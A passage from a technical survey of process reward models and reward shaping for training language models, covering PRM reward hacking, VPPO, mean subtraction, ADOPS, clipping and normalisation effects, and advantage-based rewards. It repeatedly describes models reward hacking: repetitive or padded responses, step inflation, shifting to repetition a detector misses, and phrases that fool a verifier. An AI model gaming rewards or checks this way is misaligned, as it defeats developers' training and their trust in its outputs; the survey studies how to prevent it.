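Rewarding correct answers does not fully prevent this either. In a run with double weight on the PRM, training collapsed within five updates after the model began producing long, repetitive responses that still ended in correct answers and so received full reward from the answer checker. Giving such responses a reward of zero helped little, because the model shifted to forms of repetition that the detector missed.

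### DeepSeek's verdict

Results like these have led some developers to avoid PRMs in training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the model of that name, lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. They are also hard to check for correctness, because automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels don't scale. Finally, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the process.

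DeepSeek used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether for steps or for outcomes. It checked the answers and the format with simple rules. With these rewards, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first version of the model, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME. PRMs are therefore clearly not necessary for large gains, but this result does not show whether they could add anything. The report gives no figures for its PRM experiments, and it cautions that their failure does not show that the approach cannot work.

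Other experiments had mixed results. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried several ways of dividing text into steps and several sources of step scores, including a language model as judge and checks on intermediate values. None helped at any of three model sizes on two datasets. *rePIRL* (2026) learned a PRM from expert solutions and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on its scores alone, with no reward for right answers. The model improved by 13.6 per cent on a set of 500 mathematics problems. This doesn't rule out hacking later in training, since PURE also did well with a PRM alone until about step 270.

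### Ranking stored solutions

The experiments so far measure whether training worked, which depends on much more than whether the reward preserves the best policies. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) tested preservation more directly in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*. They took about 84,000 stored solutions to 5,750 exam questions, with each line labelled +1 for good or −1 for poor. For each question, they added the step rewards to the outcome reward and checked which solutions had the highest total. If the step rewards preserve outcome incentives, all correct solutions should tie for the highest total and all wrong ones should score lower.

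| Step reward | Correct, ranked top | Correct, below the top | Wrong, ranked top | Wrong, below the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| Mean subtraction | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

With raw labels, 44.8 per cent of all solutions were correct but ranked below the top. Some of these lost only to another correct solution with more good lines, which is a milder failure than losing to a wrong one. With Delta, almost no correct solutions ranked below the top, but wrong solutions at the top rose from 3.2 to 13.5 per cent of all solutions. Part of this increase comes from ties, because Delta put about 65 per cent of all solutions at the top, compared with 11 per cent under raw labels. The share of top solutions that were wrong, however, fell from 30 to 21 per cent.

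Delta's total is the first line's label plus the outcome reward. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong solution can rank first only when no correct solution of more than one line opens with a good line. These cases include questions whose stored solutions are all wrong, where a wrong solution in first place displaces no correct one. Forbes and colleagues do not separate out those questions, so the 13.5 per cent may overstate the harm.

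*Mean subtraction* is the simpler of the two corrections that scored perfectly. It subtracts the solution's average step reward from each step:

$$F'_t = F_t - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} F_k.$$

Subtracting the mean score from each step's score makes the rewards add up to zero, however long the solution is. For example, scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10 become +0.30, +0.25 and −0.55. *ADOPS* (action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping) changes the rewards only where necessary. It raises the total for a correct solution whose step rewards are too low for it to tie for first place, and lowers the total for a wrong solution whose step rewards would put it first. Unlike mean subtraction, it can therefore leave one wrong solution with a higher total than another.

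The test ranked stored solutions and did not train a model. For mean subtraction, the zeros also follow from the algebra, since the correction adds zero to every solution's score and so can't change any ranking. The test could not reveal a weakness the correction has in training, where the average depends on steps the model hasn't written yet. Forbes and colleagues deliberately drop a condition from earlier work that restricted such dependence.

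Suppose the first step scores 0.5 and the model then chooses between a last step A, which scores 1, and a last step B, which scores 0. The average is 0.75 with A and 0.25 with B, so A's reward is +0.25 and B's is −0.25. The first step's reward is −0.25 with A and +0.25 with B, so both totals are zero. But most algorithms credit a step only with the rewards from that point on, which puts A ahead by 0.50. If B led to the right answer 30 percentage points more often and a right answer were worth 1, the update would still favour A. Crediting every step with the whole total, which is zero, would avoid this error, but then the step rewards would have no effect.

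### Using the PRM only to find the first error

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use much less of the PRM's output. Their method, VPPO (verifiable prefix policy optimisation), uses the PRM only to find the first incorrect step when the answer is wrong. They argue that nobody can say exactly what a step should score, but the first error has a definite position, and standard tests measure how well PRMs find it.

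A right answer gets a reward of 1, as usual. For a wrong answer, VPPO places a reward of α = 0.5 at the end of the correct steps before the first error. Those steps therefore receive credit of 0.5, and the error and everything after it receive none.

The PRM's mistakes matter less here than when its scores serve directly as rewards. Liu and colleagues treat the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first error. On 1,700 wrong solutions with known errors, this rule correctly located the first error 63.2 per cent of the time. It chose too early a step in another 25.0 per cent and found no error in 4.5 per cent, in which case VPPO gives no reward. It chose too late a step, and so led VPPO to reward a faulty one, in only the remaining 7.3 per cent.

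Wrong solutions often contain correct steps worth rewarding. In a sample of 3,000 wrong solutions from training, 88 per cent had at least one correct step, and on average 34 per cent of the steps came before the first error. Liu and colleagues also took 30 competition problems and restarted the model from the correct beginnings of its failed attempts. The model then solved, at least once, eight problems that it had failed in all 32 original attempts. The comparison is uneven, though, because the model made 32 new attempts from each beginning, so it could have up to 1,024 attempts at a single problem.

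VPPO's first version still caused step inflation. The model learned to break its work into tiny steps, so that more of the text came before the first error. It took 26 steps to solve a short algebra problem that a model trained with the corrected version solved in four. The inflation occurred because each additional step before the error received credit of 0.5 instead of zero. The total reward for a wrong solution never exceeded 0.5, so bounding the total is not enough to prevent inflation. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by not rewarding the last part of the correct text, over a length equal to the question's.

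The table shows average accuracy on eight sets of mathematics problems. VPPO does not divide rewards by their standard deviation, so the fairest comparison is with a version of GRPO that also omits this division. The method in the third row mixes the average PRM score with correctness.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| GRPO without the division | 34.0% | 37.0% | 43.3% |
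| Average PRM score and correctness | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| VPPO, whole correct beginning | 34.4% | – | – |
| VPPO, shortened beginning | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

VPPO beats the fairer baseline by 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points, but this advantage depends on keeping α well below 1. With α = 0.9, accuracy on the first model fell to 33.0 per cent, below both versions of GRPO.

### What each remedy preserves

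The table below applies the different rewards to five invented solutions to the prime-number problem. The first has three steps with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90. The second starts in an unusual way that scores only 0.60. The wrong solution makes a mistake in its last step, which scores 0.10. Each padded solution has ten extra steps that score 0.70. The bare problem scores 0.60, and Clip's threshold is 0.80. The figures in the table are totals of the step rewards, without the reward for a right answer.

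| Step reward | Right | Right, unusual start | Right, padded | Wrong | Wrong, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 2.75 | 2.40 | 9.75 | 1.95 | 8.95 |
| Average score | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Clip | 0 | −0.20 | −1.00 | −0.70 | −1.70 |
| Delta | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Lowest score | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| First error (VPPO) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
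| Mean subtraction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in score, ending at zero | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

Summing the step scores does not preserve the original ranking. Even if a right answer is worth 5, the padded wrong solution scores higher than the short right one. Clip, Delta and taking the lowest score all remove the incentive to pad, but they still favour some right answers over others, so they change which policies are best.

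VPPO gives every right answer the same total and every wrong answer less, so if the model can solve a problem reliably, its best policies are the same as under the outcome reward. When it can't, they may differ. A strategy that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and earns 0.50 for a good start when it fails, averages 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.80. One that succeeds 70 per cent of the time, but goes wrong at the first step when it fails, averages only 0.70, even though the outcome reward would favour it.

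The last two rows give every solution the same total, but only the change in score also gives each step the right incentive when the algorithm adds up later rewards.

Preserving outcome incentives can slow learning on problems that the model almost never solves. Liu and colleagues analyse a problem with $H$ steps, two choices at each step and only one correct path. A model that starts with random choices and learns from outcomes alone needs a number of attempts that grows roughly as $2^H / H$, which is about 52,000 for 20 steps. If the PRM locates errors perfectly, VPPO needs a number that grows only in proportion to $H$, apart from logarithmic factors, because it rewards partial progress in attempts that fail. Potential-based shaping could not produce the same speed-up in an algorithm that adds up all later rewards, because there it acts only as a baseline.

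## Clipping, discounting and normalising the rewards

When each step is rewarded for the change in an estimate, the intermediate estimates cancel only if the training algorithm adds up the rewards unaltered. Most training programs alter the rewards first, usually to keep learning stable. They clip negative rewards, discount later ones, or rescale each turn's rewards across a group of attempts. Any of these changes can leave intermediate estimates in the total.

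### Clipping at zero

Clipping at zero replaces every negative reward with zero, so a step earns credit for raising the estimate but loses nothing for lowering it. In the earlier market example, the probability of the true answer went from 0.25 to 0.50, then to 0.40 and 0.80, and the rewards added up to 1.68 bits. With clipping, the fall to 0.40 gets a reward of zero and the total is 2 bits. Each further drop from 0.50 to 0.40 and back adds 0.32 bits.

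For any path of the potential Φ, the clipped rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1},\, 0) \;=\; \Phi_T - \Phi_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(\Phi_{t-1} - \Phi_t,\, 0).$$

The last sum is the total distance the potential fell along the way. Of two attempts that end at the same estimate, the one whose estimate fell more in total earns more, and only a limit on the number of steps caps the gain. The bicycle reward has the same flaw. Although a language model cannot return to an earlier text, it can return to an earlier estimate, for instance by raising a doubt and then settling it.

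Clipping also favours gambles within a single step. Suppose one step reliably raises the estimate by 0.5 bits, while another is equally likely to raise or lower it by 2 bits. The second step's average reward is zero without clipping but 1 bit with it, which exceeds the first step's 0.5 bits.

Capping both positive and negative rewards also breaks the cancellation. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) track which task requirements an agent has met and reward each step with the change in a progress score between 0 and 1. In most configurations, they cap the change at 0.3 in either direction. A mistake that lowers the score by 0.6 in one step then receives a penalty of only 0.3, while repairing it in two steps of 0.3 receives a total reward of 0.6. They note that capping, discounting and group normalisation can each stop the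 sum from telescoping, and they don't claim policy invariance for the rewards they use.

### Discounting plain differences

A mismatch between the discount factors in shaping and in training leaves an extra term, as the loop example showed. Many step rewards are plain differences, with no discount factor of their own. If training discounts them, they add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}) \;=\; \gamma^T\Phi_T - \Phi_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi_t.$$

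The weights on $\Phi_1, \dots, \Phi_T$ on the right add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of these potentials minus the starting potential. Unlike summed PRM scores, it therefore can't grow without limit. But the total is higher when the estimate rises earlier or falls later.

Suppose the potential is the chance of success and γ = 0.9. In the wrong solution to the prime-number problem, listing the primes raises the potential from 0.60 to 0.90 and earns 0.30. Answering 78 in the next step drops the potential to zero, which reduces the total by 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81, to −0.51. If the model inserts ten steps of filler before the wrong answer, the same drop reduces the total by only 0.28, to +0.02. The final potential is zero in both cases, so meeting the final-potential condition does not prevent this. The missing discount correction is one reason Wang and colleagues give for claiming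 no invariance for their grid-world rewards.

### A discount that shortens reasoning

The opposite mismatch, a discount in the shaping term but none in training, can be deliberate. Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, divide each solution into 8 or 16 segments. At each boundary they make the model answer at once, several times, and use the share of right answers as the potential. The credit for segment $k$ is

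$$A_k = R + \alpha\big(\gamma_k\Phi_{k+1} - \Phi_k\big),$$

where $R$ is 1 for a right final answer, α is 0.3, and $\gamma_k$ falls from 1 towards a floor of 0.9 as the segment gets longer. Compared with the plain change in potential, each segment pays an extra charge of $(1-\gamma_k)\Phi_{k+1}$. The paper calls this, in a slightly approximated form, a "reasoning tax". It is near zero while the model is still lost and highest when a long segment ends close to the answer.

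Ai and colleagues give up strict invariance because the outcome reward does not penalise long reasoning. They instead prove the weaker property that every correct solution has a higher total reward than every wrong one if α is below 0.5. *Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, also gives up strict invariance, in order to reward partial progress. It guarantees only that any run that passes the final check scores higher than any run that fails.

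That guarantee compares single attempts, so a less accurate strategy can still have the higher average reward, as in the earlier search example. In SHAPE, the tax can have only a small effect of this kind, because it is at most 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 per segment, compared with 1 for a right answer. On its own, it could outweigh a difference of about three percentage points in accuracy.

Compared with GRPO, the method raised three models' average accuracy across five sets of mathematics problems from 52.1 to 54.7 per cent, from 55.6 to 59.4 and from 74.4 to 77.5, and responses used 23 to 32 per cent fewer tokens. A constant discount of 0.9, whatever the segment's length, saved fewer tokens. Performance collapsed when the discount had a floor of 0.7. Ai and colleagues explain that with a discount below 0.875, a step that raises the potential from 7/8 to 1 earns a negative reward. They call the collapse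 mathematically inevitable, but that claim is too strong, because they report no collapse with a floor of 0.8, which is also below the threshold.

### Normalising turn by turn

Group normalisation does little harm if the program adds up each attempt's rewards and then normalises the totals. Subtracting one mean and dividing by one standard deviation leaves the attempts at a problem in the same order, though it changes how much each problem counts in training. Subtracting the mean also removes any starting estimate that the attempts share, as *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) notes for a model that earns rewards by changing a listener's beliefs.

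Normalising each turn separately is another matter. Let $\sigma_t$ be the standard deviation, across the group, of the rewards for turn $t$. Dividing each change by its own $\sigma_t$ leaves the intermediate potential $\Phi_t$ in the total with weight

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_t} - \frac{1}{\sigma_{t+1}},$$

which is zero only if the two turns have the same spread. Suppose the spread is 2 bits in the first turn and 0.5 in the second. Lowering the estimate by 1 bit in the first turn costs 0.5, and restoring it in the second earns 2. The attempt gains 1.5 for ending up where it began.

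Some turn-level methods also leave later progress out of a turn's credit, which makes that part of training myopic. For example, a model might have a choice of two questions. The first raises the estimate by 1 bit, but the best follow-up adds only 0.5. The second raises it by 0.5 bits and allows a follow-up that adds 2. Myopic training favours the first question because its immediate gain is larger, even though the second leads to a total gain of 2.5 bits rather than 1.5.

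Myopia, or crediting each step only with its own change in potential, does no harm if the potential is the model's own chance of eventual success, because that chance already accounts for later steps. The average change in potential after a step is then exactly how much better the step is than the model's usual choice. SHAPE also credits each segment this way, but its potential is not the model's chance of eventual success. It relies on test answers limited to 16 tokens, which measure whether the model could answer immediately, so it may miss the value of a useful preparatory step.

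Ai and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), which in their notation gives segment $k$ the credit $R + \alpha(R - \Phi_k)$. They argue that a model can gain credit by letting its potential fall and then recovering, since a low $\Phi_k$ increases the credit. But $\Phi_k$ depends only on the text before segment $k$, so it acts as a baseline, and the earlier segment that lowered the potential gets no extra credit for doing so. As evidence, they report that falls in potential were more erratic under MRT late in training, but noisier learning would explain that equally well.

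*TACO* rewards a tool call for the difference it makes to the model's answer. It normalises this difference across the group and applies a kind of clipping, dropping the term when the tool made the answer worse. The penalty then comes from the final answer's reward and applies to the code and the reasoning that follows the code.

The paper offers its invariance proof only as "a soundness argument", partly because of normalisation, but the proof also has a gap. The starting potential comes after the model's first stretch of reasoning, so the model can influence it. If a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, an attempt that is wrong before the tool call and right afterwards earns a difference of 2, while one that is right throughout earns 0. This gives the model an incentive to leave the work to the tool. *TACO*'s training curves show no sign of this behaviour, since responses became shorter,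 and the term has a weight of only 0.15. Average accuracy on twelve tests stayed between 67.7 and 68.1 per cent for weights from 0.05 to 0.5.

### Twenty Questions with clipped rewards

The result hardest to reconcile with the theory comes from a method that clips at zero, normalises turn by turn and gives myopic credit for progress. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, to play Twenty Questions. Each model asks yes-or-no questions to find a secret word, and a larger model, Qwen3-14B, answers them. A game ends when a question mentions the word, or after 20 turns.

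After each turn, the training program inserts the opening of a guess and reads off the probability $b_t$ that the model gives to the secret word. The method, ΔBelief-RL, then rewards the turn with

$$r_t = r_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \max(\log b_t - \log b_{t-1},\, 0) + r_{\text{penalty}}.$$

A win adds 2 to the reward for every turn of the game, and λ is 0.1. The penalty is 0.05 for each turn, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one. The program plays 16 games with each word and normalises the rewards turn by turn. Each turn's credit therefore reflects the result of the whole game and the change in belief from that turn only.

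Both models had first learned from successful games played by Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table gives the share of games they won with words they had not seen in training.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Example games only | 9.97% | 13.34% |
| Then outcome rewards | 16.54% | 24.36% |
| Then ΔBelief-RL | 24.80% | 33.72% |

Another table in the paper gives 35.65 per cent for the larger model. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far bigger model not trained specifically for the game, won 14.35 per cent of its games. The advantage over outcome training also appeared on other tasks. On short murder mysteries with up to five suspects, the 4B model's single-attempt success rate was 28.5 percentage points higher than the outcome-trained model's. The trained models also kept improving when games could run to 50 turns.

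The outcome-only runs had the same penalties but gave every turn of a game the same credit, so some of the improvement may come from turn-level credit for penalties rather than from the belief reward.

The ablations give more direct evidence about clipping. The model trained noticeably worse without clipping, when each change was squashed smoothly into the range −1 to 1, and when changes were measured against a lagging copy of the model. The two best versions kept only positive rewards, and the better of them used simple clipping. Training was stable at a weight of λ = 0.05, did best at 0.1, and collapsed at 0.5 and above.

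### Why clipping may have helped

According to the theory, a model that maximised the sum of these rewards should sometimes let its belief fall and then recover. A fall and a recovery take two turns, which incur 0.10 in penalties. With natural logarithms, recovering $d$ units adds $0.1d$ to the reward, so the detour raises the total whenever $d$ exceeds 1, which happens when the probability of the secret word drops below about 37 per cent of its earlier value. Auzina and colleagues report single-turn changes from about −22 to +24. Recovering 20 units would add 2, as much as a win adds to the reward for a turn. The penalties and the 20-turn limit restrain this pumping but don't remove the incentive for it.

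Judging by the reported measurements, the trained models did not pump the rewards, which would have lengthened the games. As training went on, they needed fewer questions and repeated themselves less, and both improvements came faster than with outcome rewards.

One likely reason is that each turn's belief reward ignores what happens in later turns. A turn that lowers the belief gets a belief reward of zero, which is usually below the group's average, and it gets no credit for the later recovery. Training therefore doesn't directly reinforce lowering the belief in order to raise it again. Clipping would encourage that only in a learner that also counted later belief rewards. Ignoring later changes in belief also does little harm in this game. When Auzina and colleagues took models without reinforcement learning and picked, at each turn, whichever of eight candidate questions raised the belief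 most, the models won considerably more often.

A short training run also strengthens only habits that already appear in sampled games, and a model that has just learned from short, successful games will rarely produce a deliberate detour. The experiment measures only the behaviour that a short run produces, which can be quite different from the behaviour that maximises the reward.

None of this explains why clipping *beat* the signed reward. Auzina and colleagues suggest that large negative values swamp the reward for winning and destabilise learning. This is plausible, but dividing by the group's standard deviation already limits the size of any single game's credit, to about 3.9 in a group of 16 games. An extreme fall can still inflate the standard deviation, so that the difference between winning and losing counts for much less in that turn.

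The nature of the game suggests another explanation. If every question has one truthful answer for each word, a truthful reply can never lower the probability that an ideal reasoner gives to the secret word, because Bayes' rule divides that probability by the probability the asker had given to the reply, which is at most one. Clipping would then change nothing. Any fall comes from an error in the model's estimate or in the answerer's reply, and the answerer did make errors. With "honeycrisp" as the secret word, it agreed in one game that the word was a red apple like a Granny Smith or a Fuji, and in another denied that it was a red apple like a Granny Smith, a Gala or a Red Delicious. Clipping may therefore have removed mostly noise. If so, the result should not carry over to mathematics, where a step can be wrong and a fall in the estimate is often the right signal.

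Mathematics provides some evidence, but it is less clear than it looks. *PACR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) also rewards increases in the log-probability of the true answer. Its simpler version rewards the share of steps that raise this log-probability, so nine tiny rises and one enormous fall score 0.9. Its stronger version computes a discounted sum of the plain differences in log-probability at later steps, including falls. It then rescales these sums across eight attempts, so that at each step the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

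Yoon and colleagues compared this rescaling with subtracting the average of the other attempts, which gives some steps negative credit. The second version learned faster at first but levelled off lower, and they conclude that penalising intermediate steps cuts exploration short. However, subtracting the lowest value moves all the attempts up together, so a step followed by falling confidence still gets less credit than steps in the other attempts. The rescaling therefore changes the baseline and isn't really clipping. The two versions also differ in scale, because only the rescaling divides by the range, and a single step in their examples gains as much as 5.8. Large values could therefore explain the result at least as well as negative ones.

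For three models, the stronger version raised average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 3.0 percentage points over outcome rewards. Much of the gain comes from the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems. On the other four sets, the three models' average gains are 0.6, 0.4 and 2.1 points.

Too much weight on step rewards can harm training even without clipping. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded each part of a solution for the change in the estimated chance of success, so falls earned negative rewards. They centred these rewards within each solution and added them to the outcome-based credit. At weights of up to 1, accuracy stayed within 3 points of training on outcomes alone. At a weight of 5, it ended 12.4 points lower. Throughout the decline, the step rewards still pushed the model in almost the same direction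 as an independent estimate of what would improve accuracy. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model over-optimised the reward. The collapse of ΔBelief-RL at high λ could have a similar cause, so it is only weak evidence of pumping.

These step rewards also took a lot of computation. Estimating the chances of success used 91 per cent of the tokens generated in the main comparison, and with equal token budgets the method finished 14.3 points behind outcome rewards. ΔBelief-RL and PACR avoid most of that computation because they read a probability from the model and generate no extra solutions.

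The Twenty Questions evidence is thin because it covers two small models from one family, and the reported spread appears to come from repeated games, not repeated training runs. Singh and colleagues used many paired runs, with the same problems and random seeds for each method, to detect differences of a point or two. A similar design could distinguish between the explanations for clipping. It would compare signed belief rewards, rewards clipped at zero, and rewards capped equally in both directions, all adjusted to the same spread. It would train the same model on each version, both with myopic credit and with the sum of all later belief rewards.

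If large values are the problem, the symmetric cap should work as well as clipping at zero. If the falls are mostly noise, clipping should make no difference in a smaller game with a fixed word list and stored truthful answers, where a program can compute the beliefs exactly. If myopic credit prevents pumping, giving each turn credit for later clipped rewards should make the total fall in belief per game grow during training. The effect should be strongest without the per-turn penalty, and the model should ask more questions without winning more often.

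## Whose estimate is being improved

When a step reward is based on changes in an estimate, the estimate can come from the model being trained, as in ΔBelief-RL and IGPO, or from a separate model with its own faults, such as a PRM. The choice affects how much training costs and how fast the model learns. Under some schemes it also affects what the model learns to do, because a model can sometimes raise an estimate without reasoning any better.

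### Five sources of an estimate

| Source of the estimate | Main cost | Does it change during training? | How it can rise without better reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model's own probability for the known answer | One extra pass over a short answer per step | Yes, with every update | Text that names or lists likely answers |
| A frozen copy's probability for the known answer | The same, plus memory for a second model | No | The same, if the copy reads the model's own writing |
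| The success rate of sampled continuations | Many finished solutions per step | Yes, if the model in training writes them | Sampling luck, or faults in the answer checker |
| A learned verifier | Labels and training, then one pass per step | Only if developers retrain it | Text that merely resembles good reasoning |
| Another policy's chance of finishing correctly | Continuations by that policy, or a verifier trained on them | Not if that policy is fixed | Steps that help the other policy but not the model |

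Estimates from sampled continuations are the hardest to game, because a continuation counts only if it ends in the right answer. They also take a lot of compute and are noisy. With 20 continuations from a step that has a 50% chance of success, the standard error is about 11 percentage points.

An estimator is harder to manipulate if it doesn't read what the model writes. In *CIGPO*, the frozen model's estimate depends only on the question and the documents the trained model has opened, so the trained model can raise the estimate only by opening different documents, not by writing a confident summary.

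### When a faulty estimate changes what is best

The harm a faulty estimate can do depends on how the rewards enter training. If the potential ends at zero and each step's credit includes all later rewards, the estimate is only a baseline, so a fault can slow learning but cannot change which policies are best. For example, if a verifier gives 0.95 to any solution that contains the words "I have checked this", the model gains a reward for writing them but loses it at the end, when the potential returns to zero.

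If the final estimate stays in the total, the same fault becomes an incentive. Let $R$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and write the final estimate as $R + e$, where $e$ is its error. With weight $w$ on the step rewards, and leaving out the constant starting estimate, the model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] + w\,\mathbb{E}[R + e] = (1 + w)\,\mathbb{E}[R] + w\,\mathbb{E}[e].$$

A habit that raises the average error by 0.20 then increases reward as much as a gain of $0.20w/(1+w)$ in accuracy. At $w = 1$, the habit would increase the model's reward even if it lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points.

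With myopic credit, errors in the estimate can affect training at every step. A step that wrongly raises the estimate keeps its credit even when the next step corrects the mistake. The only estimate that avoids this problem is the model's own true chance of success.

### Advantages are safe, but values may not be

An estimate of a policy's expected outcome can stay in the total reward without distorting incentives, whichever policy it describes. Let μ be any policy, and let $V^\mu(s)$ be the expected outcome if μ takes over in state $s$. The *advantage* $A^\mu(s,a)$ is the expected outcome if μ takes over after step $a$, minus $V^\mu(s)$. For a language model without tools, this is the change in μ's expected outcome from one state to the next, so the advantages along a solution telescope to $R - V^\mu(s_1)$, where $R$ is the outcome and $s_1$ is the prompt. The potential $V^\mu$ ends at the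 outcome, which is the harmless exception to the final-potential condition.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, state the general result. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected outcome of policy π, then using μ's advantages as the only rewards gives π an expected return of

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu).$$

The second term is the same for every π, so even a very poor μ leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

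Using μ's values as rewards has no such guarantee. In Jia and colleagues' counterexample, the model first moves to state B or state C and then makes one more choice. The options are worth 1 and 0 in B, and 2/3 and 1/2 in C. The policy μ takes the worse option in both states, so its value is 0 for the move to B and 1/2 for the move to C. The table assumes that the model takes the better option at the second step.

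| First move | Outcome reward | Sum of μ's values | Sum of μ's advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| To B | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| To C | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A model rewarded with the values would move to C and lose a third of the available reward. Padding doesn't explain this, since both routes have two steps. The sum is lower for the route through B because μ's value at B is low, even though the model would do much better there than μ.

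Using a learned estimate of the advantages reintroduces error. If the estimate's average squared error is ε, the best policy under the learned rewards can fall short of the true optimum by up to $2H\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $C$ measures how much more often a policy might take some step than that step appears in the data used to measure the error. A verifier that predicts each change directly has this problem because its predictions need not telescope. Training a verifier to predict $V^\mu$ and subtracting successive predictions is safer because the intermediate errors cancel. Replacing the last prediction with the answer checker's verdict also removes the final error.

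Jia and colleagues also ask whether recorded solutions with a reward for every step contain much more information than solutions with only a total. Their method finds the step rewards whose sums best fit the recorded totals. With $n$ solutions, the resulting error in a policy's estimated return is at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The coefficient $C_\pi$ is the largest ratio between how often policy π takes a step in some state and how often the policy that produced the data does. One might expect the bound to depend on the corresponding ratio for whole solutions, which can be exponentially larger. It does not, because when many solutions pass through the same state, what came before and what comes after vary independently. Large errors in the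 two parts would then show up in the totals.

Outcome data is thus nearly as informative as process data, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. But both guarantees are weak for language models. The state is the whole text, so two solutions never share a state again after they diverge, and $C_\pi$ becomes the ratio for whole solutions. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for a related token-by-token method. A policy that doubles the probability of each of 20 steps has a ratio of about a million.

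The theorem also applies to a fixed set of recorded solutions and assumes that step rewards add up to the outcome. It therefore doesn't conflict with the large speed-up that Liu and colleagues derived for VPPO, which meets neither condition. It doesn't establish whether human judgements of correctness add useful information.

### Rewarding progress for another policy

Since the advantages of any policy are safe when added up, a developer has to decide whose advantages to use. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue for a separate policy, which they call the *prover*. The prover need not prove anything. It tries to finish the solution from each point, and a step makes progress if it raises the prover's chance of success. The credit for step $a_t$ in state $s_t$ is

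$$Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) + \alpha A^\mu(s_t, a_t),$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the trained model's own chance of success after the step, μ is the prover and α is a weight.

Using the trained model as its own prover would only multiply the ordinary average update by $1 + \alpha$. The model's advantage is $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - V^\pi(s_t)$, and the second term is a baseline, which doesn't change the average update. Good estimates of the advantage could still reduce noise, but a model that almost never succeeds has advantages close to zero at nearly every step, so they provide little guidance.

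#### An immediate bonus

The formula gives each step only its own progress under the prover and leaves out progress at later steps. This detail determines whether the method preserves outcome incentives. If each step's credit also included later progress, the prover's terms would telescope and the credit would be

$$R + \alpha\big(R - V^\mu(s_t)\big) = (1+\alpha)R - \alpha V^\mu(s_t).$$

The prover would then supply only a baseline. A separate prover can change the average direction of learning only because the progress reward is myopic, which also removes the guarantee of policy invariance. Setlur and colleagues motivate their reward with potential functions from Ng and colleagues, whose theorem does not cover this use.

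In the example with states B and C, suppose μ is the prover and the model chooses well at the second step. Moving to B then earns a credit of 1, and moving to C earns $2/3 + \alpha/2$, so the model learns to prefer C, the worse choice, whenever α exceeds 2/3. In Setlur and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, weights of 5 and 3 worked best for their two models. Those weights may be harmless on real problems, where the prover and model may mostly agree, but they are far too large to rule out such reversals.

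However, the immediate bonus can still provide a training signal when every attempt fails. For example, if listing the primes correctly raises the prover's chance of success, that step keeps its positive credit even when the model then adds them incorrectly.

#### Which provers help

A very strong prover's chance of success is a poor measure of progress because the prover can solve the problem from almost any point. Its chance of success stays near 1 whether the model takes a useful step or merely restates the question. A very weak prover is just as uninformative because it fails from every point.

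*Best-of-K* policies provide a range of provers between these extremes. They make $K$ attempts and, assuming a perfect checker, succeed if any attempt is right, so a success chance of $q$ becomes $1 - (1-q)^K$. If two steps leave the model with chances of 5 and 10 per cent, a best-of-4 prover has chances of 19 and 34 per cent, which widens the gap between the steps. If the model's chances are 30 and 50 per cent, a best-of-32 prover succeeds almost every time after either step, so the gap nearly disappears.

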